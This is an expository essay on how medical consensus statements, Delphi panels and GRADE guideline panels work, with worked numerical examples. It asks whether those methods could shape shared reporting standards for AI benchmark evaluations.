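# How scientific consensus statements are written, and whether AI evaluation can borrow the process

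## Consensus documents in medicine and evaluation reports in AI

A consensus statement is a document in which people from several organizations record what they agree on and describe the procedure they used to reach agreement. Medicine has relied on such documents for about half a century. Doctors often have to choose a treatment before research has settled which one works. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) gives absent, emerging or uncertain evidence as the usual reason for asking a group. The US National Institutes of Health held its first consensus conference in 1977. In that format, specialists present the research on a medical technology to a balanced and neutral panel, which then writes recommendations. In a method that the RAND Corporation and the UCLA School of Medicine created in the 1980s, 7 to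 15 panellists score a medical procedure from 1 to 9, first alone and then again after a discussion.

People who test AI systems now want something similar. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for public comment that the US standards agency NIST kept open until the end of March 2026, stated that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". Whether medicine can help depends first on which kind of medical document is meant, because medical groups agree on quite different kinds of things.

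### What the group agrees on

In the simplest case, a consensus document reports expert judgement. In a Delphi panel, experts rate proposals anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, so they can reconsider before voting again. The organizers set a consensus threshold, the level of agreement that counts as consensus, ideally before anyone votes. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) drew on a Delphi panel that began with 60 international experts and ran for six rounds. The organizers wanted to know what goes wrong when researchers validate AI tools for surgery, and what to do instead. Their list of best practices includes only items with more than 80% agreement, so it records what most of the panel considered good practice at the time.

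A guideline goes further and recommends what practitioners should do. Ideally, its authors start from a systematic review, which finds, appraises and summarizes all the research on a question by a stated method. Cochrane, an international organization, is the best-known producer of these reviews, and it leaves recommendations to guideline bodies. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, tells review authors not to recommend how anyone should use a treatment, because the advice may not fit a reader's setting or circumstances. Review authors may point out what bears on the decision, such as the balance of benefits and harms. They also supply a summary table. *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* (Langendam, Akl and colleagues, 2013) describes this table as listing at most seven outcomes that matter to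 patients, each with the size of the effect, the number of studies and participants, and a rating of how much confidence the estimate deserves. "Cochrane-style" guidelines therefore require both a review of the evidence and a set of recommendations that a guideline body builds on it.

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes research for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). It resembles a Cochrane review, which also summarizes evidence without making recommendations.

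A reporting checklist is less demanding than a guideline: it lists what a published study must disclose but leaves the running of the study to the researchers. The best-known examples are CONSORT, for randomized trials, and PRISMA, for systematic reviews. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of CONSORT. Medical journals call these lists "reporting guidelines", which can be confusing because they contain no advice on treating patients.

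A single project can involve more than one of these. ACCORD, which Logullo and colleagues explain, is a checklist for reporting consensus exercises, and its developers chose its items using a modified Delphi. A journal can endorse a checklist by publicly supporting it, which takes little effort, or enforce it by checking manuscripts against it and returning those that fall short. Logullo and colleagues warn readers not to take an organization's approval of a consensus document as an assurance of rigour.

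### Reporting a study well and conducting it well

A trial report can include everything on the CONSORT list even if the trial was badly designed. For example, researchers might report that they gave the new drug to patients who came in on Mondays and the old drug to everyone else. Because the report is clear, a reader can see that the design was poor. Careful researchers can also assign patients properly and forget to report how they did it. Cumpston and colleagues write that "good reporting cannot improve poor conduct", and that poor reporting can hide both good and poor conduct. Cochrane reviewers follow PRISMA for reporting and a separate set of standards, called MECIR, for conduct.

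ACCORD has the same limit. It does not cover how to run a consensus exercise, though Logullo and colleagues think researchers who use it may notice biases they would otherwise neglect. This is probably the main way a checklist could improve the research itself. Authors who know they will have to answer a question may plan their study so that they have a decent answer. A rise in the number of disclosures would not show that authors plan this way, so that has to be measured separately.

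### Evaluations, benchmarks and model reports

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. Others use open-ended tasks, and testers often have a second AI model grade the answers against a written rubric.

A benchmark leaves testers to decide which items to include, how to format the prompts (the text the model receives), how to query the model and how to score its output. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls these decisions the "evaluation protocol". The paper is from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Two testers can use the same benchmark with different protocols and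 get different scores without either having made a mistake.

Developers publish their results in a model report, often called a system card or model card, which they release with a new model. Third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not build, also publish results, and NAAIMES wrote its document for them.

### A trial and a score

In one invented example, researchers report that 62 of 100 patients recovered on a new drug, against 50 of 100 on the old one, but don't say how they decided which patients got which drug. In another, a developer writes only that "model X scored 62% on benchmark Y".

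In the trial, perhaps a computer assigned the patients at random. The two groups were then probably alike at the start, and the drug may deserve the credit. Or perhaps the doctors chose. Say that 70% of patients with mild disease recover and 30% of those with severe disease do, whichever drug they take. If the doctors gave the new drug to 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, and the old drug to 50 of each, the expected recoveries are:

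- new drug: 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 62
- old drug: 50 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.3 = 50

When a trial report omits the method of randomization, Cochrane's handbook treats it as missing information, which reviewers can take into account when they assess the trial's risk of bias. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that readers should not need to "infer what was probably done".

The developer's line has more holes in it.

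| Missing detail | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the testers used the model now on sale or an earlier or internal one |
| Prompt | Whether they asked each question plainly or adjusted the wording until the model did well |
| Tools | Whether the model could search the web or run code |
| Number of attempts | Whether 62% is the success rate on one try, or the share of questions the model got right at least once in several |
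| Scoring | Whether a program, a person or another AI model marked the answers, and whether anyone checked the marking |
| Who ran the test | Whether the figure comes from the developer, a firm the developer paid or an independent group |

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to disclose most of these. The last row concerns conflict of interest, a financial or other tie that could bias a person's judgement. Medical panels sometimes require members with such ties to stay out of the discussion or the vote, which is called recusal.

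The figure's meaning can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose the testers gave the model five independent tries at each question and counted a question as solved if any try succeeded. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, it solves the question with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which equals 0.62 when *p* ≈ 0.18. So if all the questions are equally hard for the model, it gets about 18% of them right on a single try. If it always solves 62% of the questions and never solves the others, its single-try rate is also 62%. The developer's sentence is compatible with either case and with anything in between.

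It also leaves out the number of questions. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range to expect if the test were repeated with different but similar questions, is 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 62 of 100 gives about 52% to 71%, so a rival that scored 66% may be no better. With 1,000 questions, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 65%.

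The parallel between the two results is imperfect because a trial contains its own comparison, made fair by random assignment, while a benchmark score has no control group. Readers have to compare the 62% with another model's score, which another company may have obtained with different prompts and tools. Requiring every tester to use identical settings would not entirely solve this. NAAIMES calls for the same scoring for every model but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about its ability. When protocols differ for a good reason, the remaining option is to disclose the differences.

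AI evaluators also have reasons for secrecy that seldom apply to drug trials. If they publish their test questions, later models may be trained on them, which would make the test uninformative. ISED therefore advises keeping part of each dataset private. It also advises withholding material that could help someone build a weapon. A checklist for AI evaluation would have to allow for this secrecy, perhaps by having testers describe how they built and validated any questions they cannot show.

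### Agreement as evidence and agreement as coordination

When the organizers of a panel report that 80% of its members agree a treatment helps, they are offering that agreement as evidence that it does. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the members know and whether they formed their views independently. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the case where members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them follow the eleventh, the vote will look more impressive because it is unanimous, but it will be right only 70% of the time.

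Real panels fall somewhere between those extremes. The members have often read the same studies, and a Delphi deliberately shows them how the others answered. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) adds that seeking consensus can pull answers toward an average and obscure the conditions and caveats that make expert judgement useful. High agreement in the last round is therefore probably weaker evidence than it looks. Groups also tend to use consensus methods when research is thin, so there may be no good study to check the answer against.

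Agreement can also help people coordinate. Drivers in a country all keep to the same side of the road, though either side would work. If all evaluators agreed to publish a single-try score alongside their other results, readers could compare models more easily, even if another number would have worked as well. Much of what governments want from shared AI evaluation practice is this kind of coordination. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents the NAAIMES document as a step that should make evaluations more comparable.

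Even if nobody is wrong about the facts, an agreement of this kind can fail because the large developers ignore it, or do damage by locking in a poor format. ISED worries that rigid rules will encourage gaming. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that report templates are useful, but that those who met in San Diego in 2025 could not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

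The two uses of agreement are easy to confuse. A unanimous vote to report the number of attempts would not show that the single-try score is the better measure of a model's ability. Coordination can still require evidence, since a vote cannot establish the factual claim that a checklist will make evaluations more reliable and not just easier to compare.

### The question and the evidence

People have begun trying to borrow medicine's consensus process, or part of it, for AI evaluation. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, announced Evals-consensus, an initiative that plans to use a preregistered Delphi to build agreement on evaluation practices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of such practices, and its authors are already putting the findings to experts in a Delphi.

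The medical evidence on this question is uneven. Experiments on panels can test whether the Delphi procedure improves people's judgements. Randomized trials in which editors enforce a checklist for some manuscripts but not others give the best evidence of how a checklist changes a paper. Comparisons of papers from before and after a checklist appeared are weaker, because other things changed in the same years. Histories of particular panels can show how organizers handled dissent and conflicts of interest, but not how often they handled them well. For AI, audits of published evaluation reports can establish what the reports leave out. The new consensus projects' own documents are also available, but most are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects.

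## Delphi panels: the procedure and the experiments that tested it

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that originally advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method. In an early trial, RAND's Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered anonymously. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

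The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. RAND finished its report in 1951 and kept it secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the exercise in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its purpose as getting the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts. The estimates had converged, but nobody could check whether they had moved closer to the right number.

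### How a present-day panel works

Medicine has been the biggest user of Delphi since the 1980s, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. Their manual draws on more than 40 of their own Delphi studies. Medical researchers have altered the procedure in many ways, such as by adding meetings, and there is now no single standard version. The panel that produced ACCORD, the checklist for reporting consensus exercises, is a convenient example because Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) describe nearly every step in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*.

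Two founders recruited a steering committee that included clinicians, specialists in research methods, journal editors, people who prepare medical publications (some in the drug industry) and a representative of the public. The committee published its plan before the first round, and none of its members sat on the panel.

**Candidate items.** In the original form of Delphi, panellists supply the first ideas. The ACCORD committee instead drafted 56 items from a systematic review and voted on them. Items with more than 80% support went to the panel, and the committee discussed the rest. Panellists could see what the committee had left out and could suggest additions in the first round. Even so, the committee had set most of the agenda before the panel voted.

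**Panel selection.** The organizers invited 133 people, and 72 agreed to take part. They found candidates among people who had written papers in their review, and through a newsletter, a conference and their own contacts. They looked for a spread of professions and continents. This is a sensible way to get varied views, but the panel isn't a random sample, so 80% agreement on an item doesn't mean that about 80% of researchers in general would agree.

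Panellists anonymously rated each item on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and could explain their votes. Between rounds, the organizers sent them the percentage of votes for each rating, the relevant comments and a table of any changes in wording.

Khodyakov and colleagues list three common ways to decide when to stop a Delphi panel: when answers stop changing, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a fixed number of rounds. The ACCORD organizers planned three rounds and required an item to reach the agreement threshold after at least two rounds of voting. They called an item "unstable" if it reached agreement in the first round and lost it in the second, and they rewrote such items for another vote. Stopping at the first sign of consensus would have left unstable items undetected.

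In March 2023 the steering committee held three two-hour online meetings to settle the checklist's items and wording. It used the panel's votes as guidance but made the final decisions itself. The finished checklist has 35 items.

Panellists also drop out between rounds. Of the 72 who agreed to join the ACCORD panel, 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third. Dropout can raise the level of agreement if the people who leave are the ones who disagree. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 45 of 58 panellists support an item, which is 78% and just short of an 80% threshold. If seven opponents then leave, 45 of the remaining 51 support it, or 88%, and the item passes although nobody has changed their mind. A report of a Delphi should therefore give the number of respondents in every round.

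### How the threshold decides the result

The ACCORD committee decided in advance that an item would reach consensus if at least 80% of respondents, with a minimum of 20 responding, chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It also decided to count neutral responses in the total, which can change whether an item passes. For example, if 15 people agree, three are neutral and two disagree, support is 75% and the item fails. If neutral responses were excluded, support would be 88% and the item would pass.

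In the RAND/UCLA method, panellists score a medical procedure from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that the procedure is inappropriate for the patient in question, 4 to 6 that its value is uncertain, and 7 to 9 that it is appropriate. Organizers classify the procedure by the median, or middle, score unless the panel disagrees, in which case they classify it as uncertain. In the classic nine-member panel, disagreement means that at least three members score the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three score it 7 to 9.

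To see how much depends on the choice of rule, imagine that 20 panellists rate a proposed checklist item on the same scale:

- five give it 9, five give it 8 and four give it 7
- one gives it 6 and one gives it 5
- two give it 3 and two give it 2

Suppose three of them (one who gave 7, the one who gave 6 and the one who gave 5) change their scores to 2. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the ratings before and after this change. The disagreement test is the nine-member rule scaled up to this panel's size, so disagreement means at least a third of the panel is at each end of the scale.

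| Rule for accepting the item | First set of ratings | After three people move to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% give it 7 or more | 14 of 20, or 70%: rejected | 13 of 20, or 65%: rejected |
| The median is 7 or more | 7.5: accepted | 7.5: accepted |
| The median is 7 or more, without disagreement | 4 low scores, 14 high: accepted | 7 low scores, 13 high: uncertain |

With the first set of ratings, only the 75% rule rejects the item, and it would have accepted the item if the person who gave 6 had given 7. After the change, more than a third of the panel strongly opposes the item, but the median stays the same because it doesn't depend on how low the low scores are. Only the disagreement test detects that the panel has split into two camps.

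None of these rules is the single correct one. A simple percentage is easy to explain, while the disagreement test better protects a sizeable minority. Choosing a rule after seeing the votes is a problem because, with ratings like these, organizers could announce either result. Diamond and colleagues reviewed published Delphi studies in *Defining consensus* (2014) and found that many claimed to assess consensus without defining it.

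### The threshold in a Delphi on AI risk

Even when a panel sets a threshold, readers may not know what it was. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, such as cyberattacks and false information. Among other things, they used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. The panel was very large for a Delphi, and 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

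Saeri and colleagues describe their consensus rule in three ways. In the notes to their charts, consensus means that at least 90% of ratings fall within one point of the median. Their methods section adds that more than 60% must fall exactly on the median, while a supplementary file puts this second figure at more than 50%. If 55% of experts rate a group 5 for vulnerability, 37% rate it 4 and 8% rate it lower, the median is 5 and 92% of ratings are within one point of it. This is consensus under the chart notes and the supplementary file, but not under the methods section.

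The rule may also explain part of one of the study's findings. Saeri and colleagues report that experts agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", against 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". On a scale that ends at 5, the median can be 5 only if about half the experts or more chose 5, so these items almost automatically meet a requirement that over 50% choose the median. An item with a median of 3 can more easily fail, for example if 35% choose 3 and the others divide evenly above and below. However, the requirement that 90% fall within one point of the median is easier to meet in the middle, where it allows three of the five scores instead of two. How far the rule explains the gap therefore depends on which version the researchers applied.

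The researchers set no consensus threshold for the severity of each risk, and instead asked experts to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm and averaged the results. The average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, if nobody takes extra precautions, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. But Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. An average of 10% could come from a panel in which everyone thinks 10%, or from one in which most people think 2% and a minority thinks 40%. Leaving out a threshold was reasonable, since a single cut-off would have hidden this uncertainty, but it means that the averages shouldn't be called a consensus.

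### Experiments with known answers

Testing whether a Delphi makes people more accurate requires questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments that Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND ran with such questions in 1968. Their panellists were mostly UCLA students, and the questions asked for almanac facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make an informed guess. After each round, the experimenters showed them the group's median and the range that contained the middle half of the answers.

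In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five and answered 20 questions. Each group discussed half of the questions face to face and answered the other half by anonymous questionnaire, with the halves swapped between groups so that both methods were used on every question. The questionnaire groups came closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion groups on 7. The difference is not statistically significant, because 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time, but a separate analysis that ranked the answers did favour the questionnaires.

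A second experiment combined the two methods. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's results and answered again. The group median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes and answered a third time. This time the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which teams forecast economic indices. When teams that had used Delphi met afterwards to discuss nine of their forecasts, they made seven of them worse. Teams that had worked informally from the start improved six of nine.

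These numbers are small, but they raise the question of whether a meeting helps in medicine, where organizers often add one to a Delphi. However, the students had little to offer one another except more guesses, and Dalkey stresses that no experiment fed new factual information into the process. Discussion may well help more when participants have information to share, as when a clinician tells a meeting that a proposed rule would be impossible to follow in a small hospital.

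The larger set of results concerns the effect of feedback. Between the first and second rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. It therefore improved in 64% of the cases where it changed, which would be unlikely by chance. None of the 11 groups got worse more often than it got better. However, the gains were mostly small, and much less impressive than how much people's answers converged.

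To test whether people improve simply by thinking again, the experimenters asked two groups to answer a second time without seeing anyone else's answers. In the group that answered again a day later, the median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. In the group that waited half an hour, it improved on four and got worse on seven. So the feedback does seem to have caused the improvement. Adding the reasons behind people's answers made no further difference. That is a little discouraging for modern panels, whose organizers put a lot of work into collecting comments, though reasons may matter more on questions that people can argue about.

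Another of Dalkey's results bears on how organizers choose experts. The students rated their own competence on each question, and those who rated themselves highly were never more accurate as a group than the full panel. The whole group's average self-rating was more informative, since groups tended to make smaller errors on questions where their members felt confident. Saeri and colleagues screened their AI experts for professional experience or publications, but then let them decide which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Professionals may judge their own knowledge better than students do, but Dalkey's result gives some reason for caution about letting them select themselves.

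Later experiments gave broadly similar results. In their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups usually did better than ordinary discussion groups, and usually better than a simple average of people's first answers. Their *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) treats Delphi as a forecasting tool and takes the average of the last round's estimates as the group's answer.

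### Would another panel agree?

Putting the same questions to a second panel can at least show whether the answers depend on who was invited. Dalkey did this with his almanac data by drawing pairs of groups at random and comparing their medians. The larger the groups, the more closely their answers matched. He thought this should hold as long as members are drawn at random from the pool of experts, but added that the members of small advisory groups probably never are.

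In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures* (1998), Shekelle and colleagues had separate panels use the RAND/UCLA method to rate the same cases for heart procedures and hysterectomy. The panels agreed on which operations were inappropriate more often than chance would produce, but they were some way from unanimous, so whether a patient's operation counted as unnecessary depended partly on which panel rated it.

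The same presumably goes for panels that write checklists. A different panel would probably keep an item with 95% support but might drop one with 81%, and a reader who sees only the final list can't tell the two apart. Organizers could help by publishing the vote on each item.

### Convergence and conformity

The most hostile assessment of Delphi also came from RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that nobody should use the method until experiments had established its principles scientifically. The book version, *Delphi Critique*, criticizes vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues and unsystematic selection of experts, and describes the outcome as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Sackman compared it to an illusion in which people who stare at a fixed point of light in a dark room usually see it move. When they hear one another's estimates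 of how far it has moved, their estimates converge, even though the light has not moved.

Dalkey's data partly support this. The further a student's first answer was from the group's median, the more likely the student was to change it. Students whose answers were far from the truth also tended to move toward it, which suggests that they had some further knowledge to use, but the median influenced them much more. Dalkey also found that agreement was, on average, a sign of accuracy in the first round, when the group's error tended to be larger on questions with more widely spread answers. In the second round the answers were much closer together, but the errors hadn't shrunk to match. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence".

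Organizers usually apply the consensus threshold to the last round. If they also published the first-round votes, readers could see how much of the agreement existed before panelists knew what the others thought.

But conformity alone can't explain Dalkey's results. Suppose five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The median is 30, and if they all move toward 30, or all the way to it, the median is still 30. It can change only if somebody crosses from one side to the other. In the experiments, the median changed on 140 of the 220 questions, more often than not for the better.

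Dalkey also noticed that people who stuck to their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed. When that is so, some conformity helps. Suppose the right answer is 100, two people who will not budge say 110, and two less certain people say 210. The average is 160. If the less certain pair move halfway to the average, to 185, the new average is 147.5, which is closer to the truth. If the better-informed members gave way instead, the average would move further from the truth. Anonymity is supposed to make this less likely, since nobody can tell which opinion belongs to the most senior panelist.

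Sackman's *Delphi Critique* claims considerable evidence that experts and laypeople produce indistinguishable results in most cases. If so, Dalkey's students were a fair substitute for experts, and the experiments deserve more weight than they might seem to. But it would then be hard to justify recruiting experts. Sackman also admitted that the book does not systematically compare Delphi with rival methods, so it gives little reason to think that an ordinary committee would do better.

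On balance, the experiments seem to show that anonymous feedback makes a group's estimate of a fact somewhat more accurate on average. They give less support to the way medical panels use the method. Dalkey took the median as the group's answer and was content to let members keep disagreeing, because this relieved them of the pressure to conform. When organizers add a threshold, an item is kept only if enough members agree on it, which gives everyone involved a reason to want agreement.

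### What ACCORD asks organizers to disclose

So the result of a Delphi can depend on who set the agenda, who dropped out, what feedback people received and how the organizers defined consensus. Published reports have often left these things out. Before drafting ACCORD, members of its steering committee carried out a systematic review and found 18 studies of how well researchers report consensus exercises, 14 of which dealt only with Delphi. The recurring faults included:

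- no explanation of how the organizers chose the panel or the steering committee
- no information on the panellists' backgrounds
- no definition of consensus
- no response rates for each round
- no account of how far votes were anonymous, or of what feedback panellists received

The committee based its draft items on this review. Gattrell and colleagues found that existing guidance was either specific to one field, such as palliative care, or contained very little about consensus. Of the 35 items in the final checklist, 21 concern methods and five concern results. Six cover the title, introduction and discussion, and three cover other information.

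The study of AI risks shows how useful this sort of disclosure can be. Saeri and colleagues published their data, the numbers of experts for each risk and examples of the feedback. Readers can therefore learn that the experts saw AI-generated summaries of one another's comments alongside the comments themselves, which matters because whoever or whatever writes a summary influences which arguments people notice. Readers can also learn that the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which probably worked against convergence because keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. Because the study gives its consensus rule in several places, readers can also see that the versions differ.

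A team writing a consensus document for AI evaluation could follow most of ACCORD unchanged. Gattrell and colleagues say they did not intend it for use outside health research, but almost none of the faults listed above are specific to medicine. ACCORD doesn't cover how to judge whether a panel was well run, but the RAND manual by Khodyakov and colleagues includes an appraisal tool for this that isn't specific to any one discipline.

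### Questions without a true answer

Dalkey was clear that the RAND experiments had dealt only with facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa, which he could look up. A panel has no such answer to consult when it decides whether a checklist for AI evaluation should require testers to report how many attempts a model had at each question. It has to judge whether the information is worth the effort of supplying it, which depends partly on what its members value.

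He did suggest ways to test Delphi on value judgements. If a panel is trying to identify a right answer, he argued, its members' ratings should form a sensible pattern rather than scatter at random. Feedback should bring the ratings closer together, and two similar panels should reach similar conclusions. These tests could show that an exercise was worthless, but not that the panel was right, since two panels that share a blind spot will also agree.

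Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement in their results over who is vulnerable to a risk as mostly factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it. They attribute disagreement over who is responsible largely to people's views about liability and blame, so more data wouldn't resolve it.

Many proposed checklist items combine a factual claim with a value judgment. "Evaluators should disclose the prompt" rests partly on the claim that changing the prompt can change a model's score by enough to matter. A researcher can test that without a Delphi panel by running the same model on the same benchmark with ten different prompts and comparing the scores. A panel is needed to judge whether the benefit of disclosure justifies the extra work or the risk of revealing test questions. Organizers could ask about the factual claim and the judgment separately, and give panellists the experimental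 results before they vote.

Experimenters could also test the procedure by evaluating the checklist it produces. One team could draft a checklist using a Delphi while a small committee drafted another in an afternoon. The experimenters could then randomly assign evaluators to one of the checklists, and ask independent testers to repeat the evaluations from the written reports alone. If the testers did equally well with both sets of reports, the Delphi would have added little to the quality of the reports, though it might still have made people more willing to use the checklist.

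## Guideline panels: from systematic review to recommendation

A Delphi panel can vote on an item without anyone reviewing the research on it. Guideline panels should start from the research, but medicine took decades to work out how. One early attempt looked more like a court hearing than a literature review.

### The NIH conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a program of consensus conferences from 1977 to 2013. Each panel worked somewhat like a jury. Its members had not publicly taken sides on the question, and within two or three days they heard testimony in public, withdrew to write a statement and presented it before the conference ended. The program produced more than 160 statements, according to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*, and many other countries copied it. Olszewski (2018) points out in *Lost in Translation* that the program began when relations between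 the American public and the medical profession were at a low point. This may be part of the reason the hearings were public.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that the conferences helped to resolve medical controversies. *Miriam Solomon's Making Medical Knowledge*, Wilde's review of her book, summarizes her argument that the conferences tended to take place after researchers had already settled the matter. In later years, panels also received a report on the evidence beforehand, and Solomon thinks this report more or less determined their conclusions.

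NIH's criteria partly support this. NIH held a conference when a topic had a strong body of evidence that had not yet reached widespread clinical practice, according to its *About the Consensus Development Program*. If the evidence was strong, many specialists presumably knew what it showed. There were exceptions, such as the 1997 mammography conference, held while experts were still arguing.

But by the same criteria, the conferences could be defended as being mainly for doctors who had not followed the research. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, who oppose Solomon on this, distinguish agreement among scientists from the agreement that scientists pass on to everyone else. A conference that comes too late to help researchers agree may still be in time to tell family doctors what the researchers agreed on. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation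 du public* takes a middle position and proposes re-examining the NIH conferences to see whether the public forum affected the recommendations. That seems the right way to settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree partly about what happened at the conferences.

If Solomon is right about the timing, the NIH conferences seldom ended open disputes, which is a reason to doubt that a conference would end one about AI evaluation.

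### From a question to a rating of the evidence

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, revised its definition of a guideline. Its definition from about 20 years earlier asked only for "systematically developed statements" that help doctors and patients decide on care. The new definition requires a systematic review and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives, which distinguishes guidelines from consensus statements.

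The World Health Organization's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020) is a good example of the newer process. It gives advice on using corticosteroids, which are cheap anti-inflammatory drugs such as dexamethasone, for people with COVID-19. It also includes the panel's votes and the outvoted members' reasons.

Panels usually write their question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) gives detailed guidance on doing this. Here the population was people with COVID-19, the intervention was steroids by mouth or injection, and the comparison was usual care. The outcomes included death within 28 days, the need for a ventilator and side effects. Before their first meeting, the 23 panel members considered how much each outcome matters to patients.

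**The systematic review.** Panels can't always rely on an existing review. *Usefulness of Cochrane Reviews in Clinical Guideline Development* found that fewer than a third of the Danish Health Authority's evidence-based recommendations drew on a Cochrane review. WHO arranged for the investigators of seven steroid trials to pool their data. In all, the panel had eight randomized trials with 7,184 patients. The largest was RECOVERY, a British trial in which 22.9% of patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those on usual care.

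The panel considered three groups of patients separately. Critical patients needed life support such as a ventilator, severe patients had low blood oxygen or serious trouble breathing, and non-severe patients had none of these signs.

| Patients | Number with data on deaths | Deaths per 1,000 with steroids, compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,703 | 87 fewer | 124 fewer to 41 fewer | Moderate |
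| Severe | 3,883 | 67 fewer | 100 fewer to 27 fewer | Moderate |
| Non-severe | 1,535 | 39 more | 12 fewer to 107 more | Low |

The methods team calculated the figures per 1,000 by applying the relative effect to patients' risk without the drug. Steroids cut severe patients' risk of death by about a fifth. About a third of these patients died without steroids, so treatment would prevent roughly 67 deaths per 1,000. Where only 10% die without steroids, the same relative effect would prevent about 20 deaths per 1,000.

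**Certainty.** The last column of the table comes from GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence and grading recommendations. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomized trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, start at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating:

- risk of bias: researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results
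- inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision: the confidence interval is too wide
- publication bias: researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished

Whether a confidence interval is too wide depends on what the panel wants to know. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of steroids for pneumonia, which led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers ask only whether steroids save any lives, the certainty rating stays the same because the whole interval shows fewer deaths. If they ask whether steroids save enough lives to matter, and set the threshold at 10 per 1,000, the rating drops because the interval includes smaller effects. If they set it at 5, the rating doesn't drop. Two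 careful teams could therefore rate identical data differently because they disagree about how large a benefit must be to matter.

The evidence on non-severe COVID-19 came from a randomized trial, RECOVERY, so its certainty rating started at high. The methods team lowered the rating one level for imprecision, because the interval ran from 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with steroids to 107 more. They lowered it another level, to low, for risk of bias, because the trial was not blinded and doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. Guyatt and colleagues usually take off two levels for imprecision when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. A team that followed this practice and considered 12 lives per 1,000 important would have rated the evidence very low.

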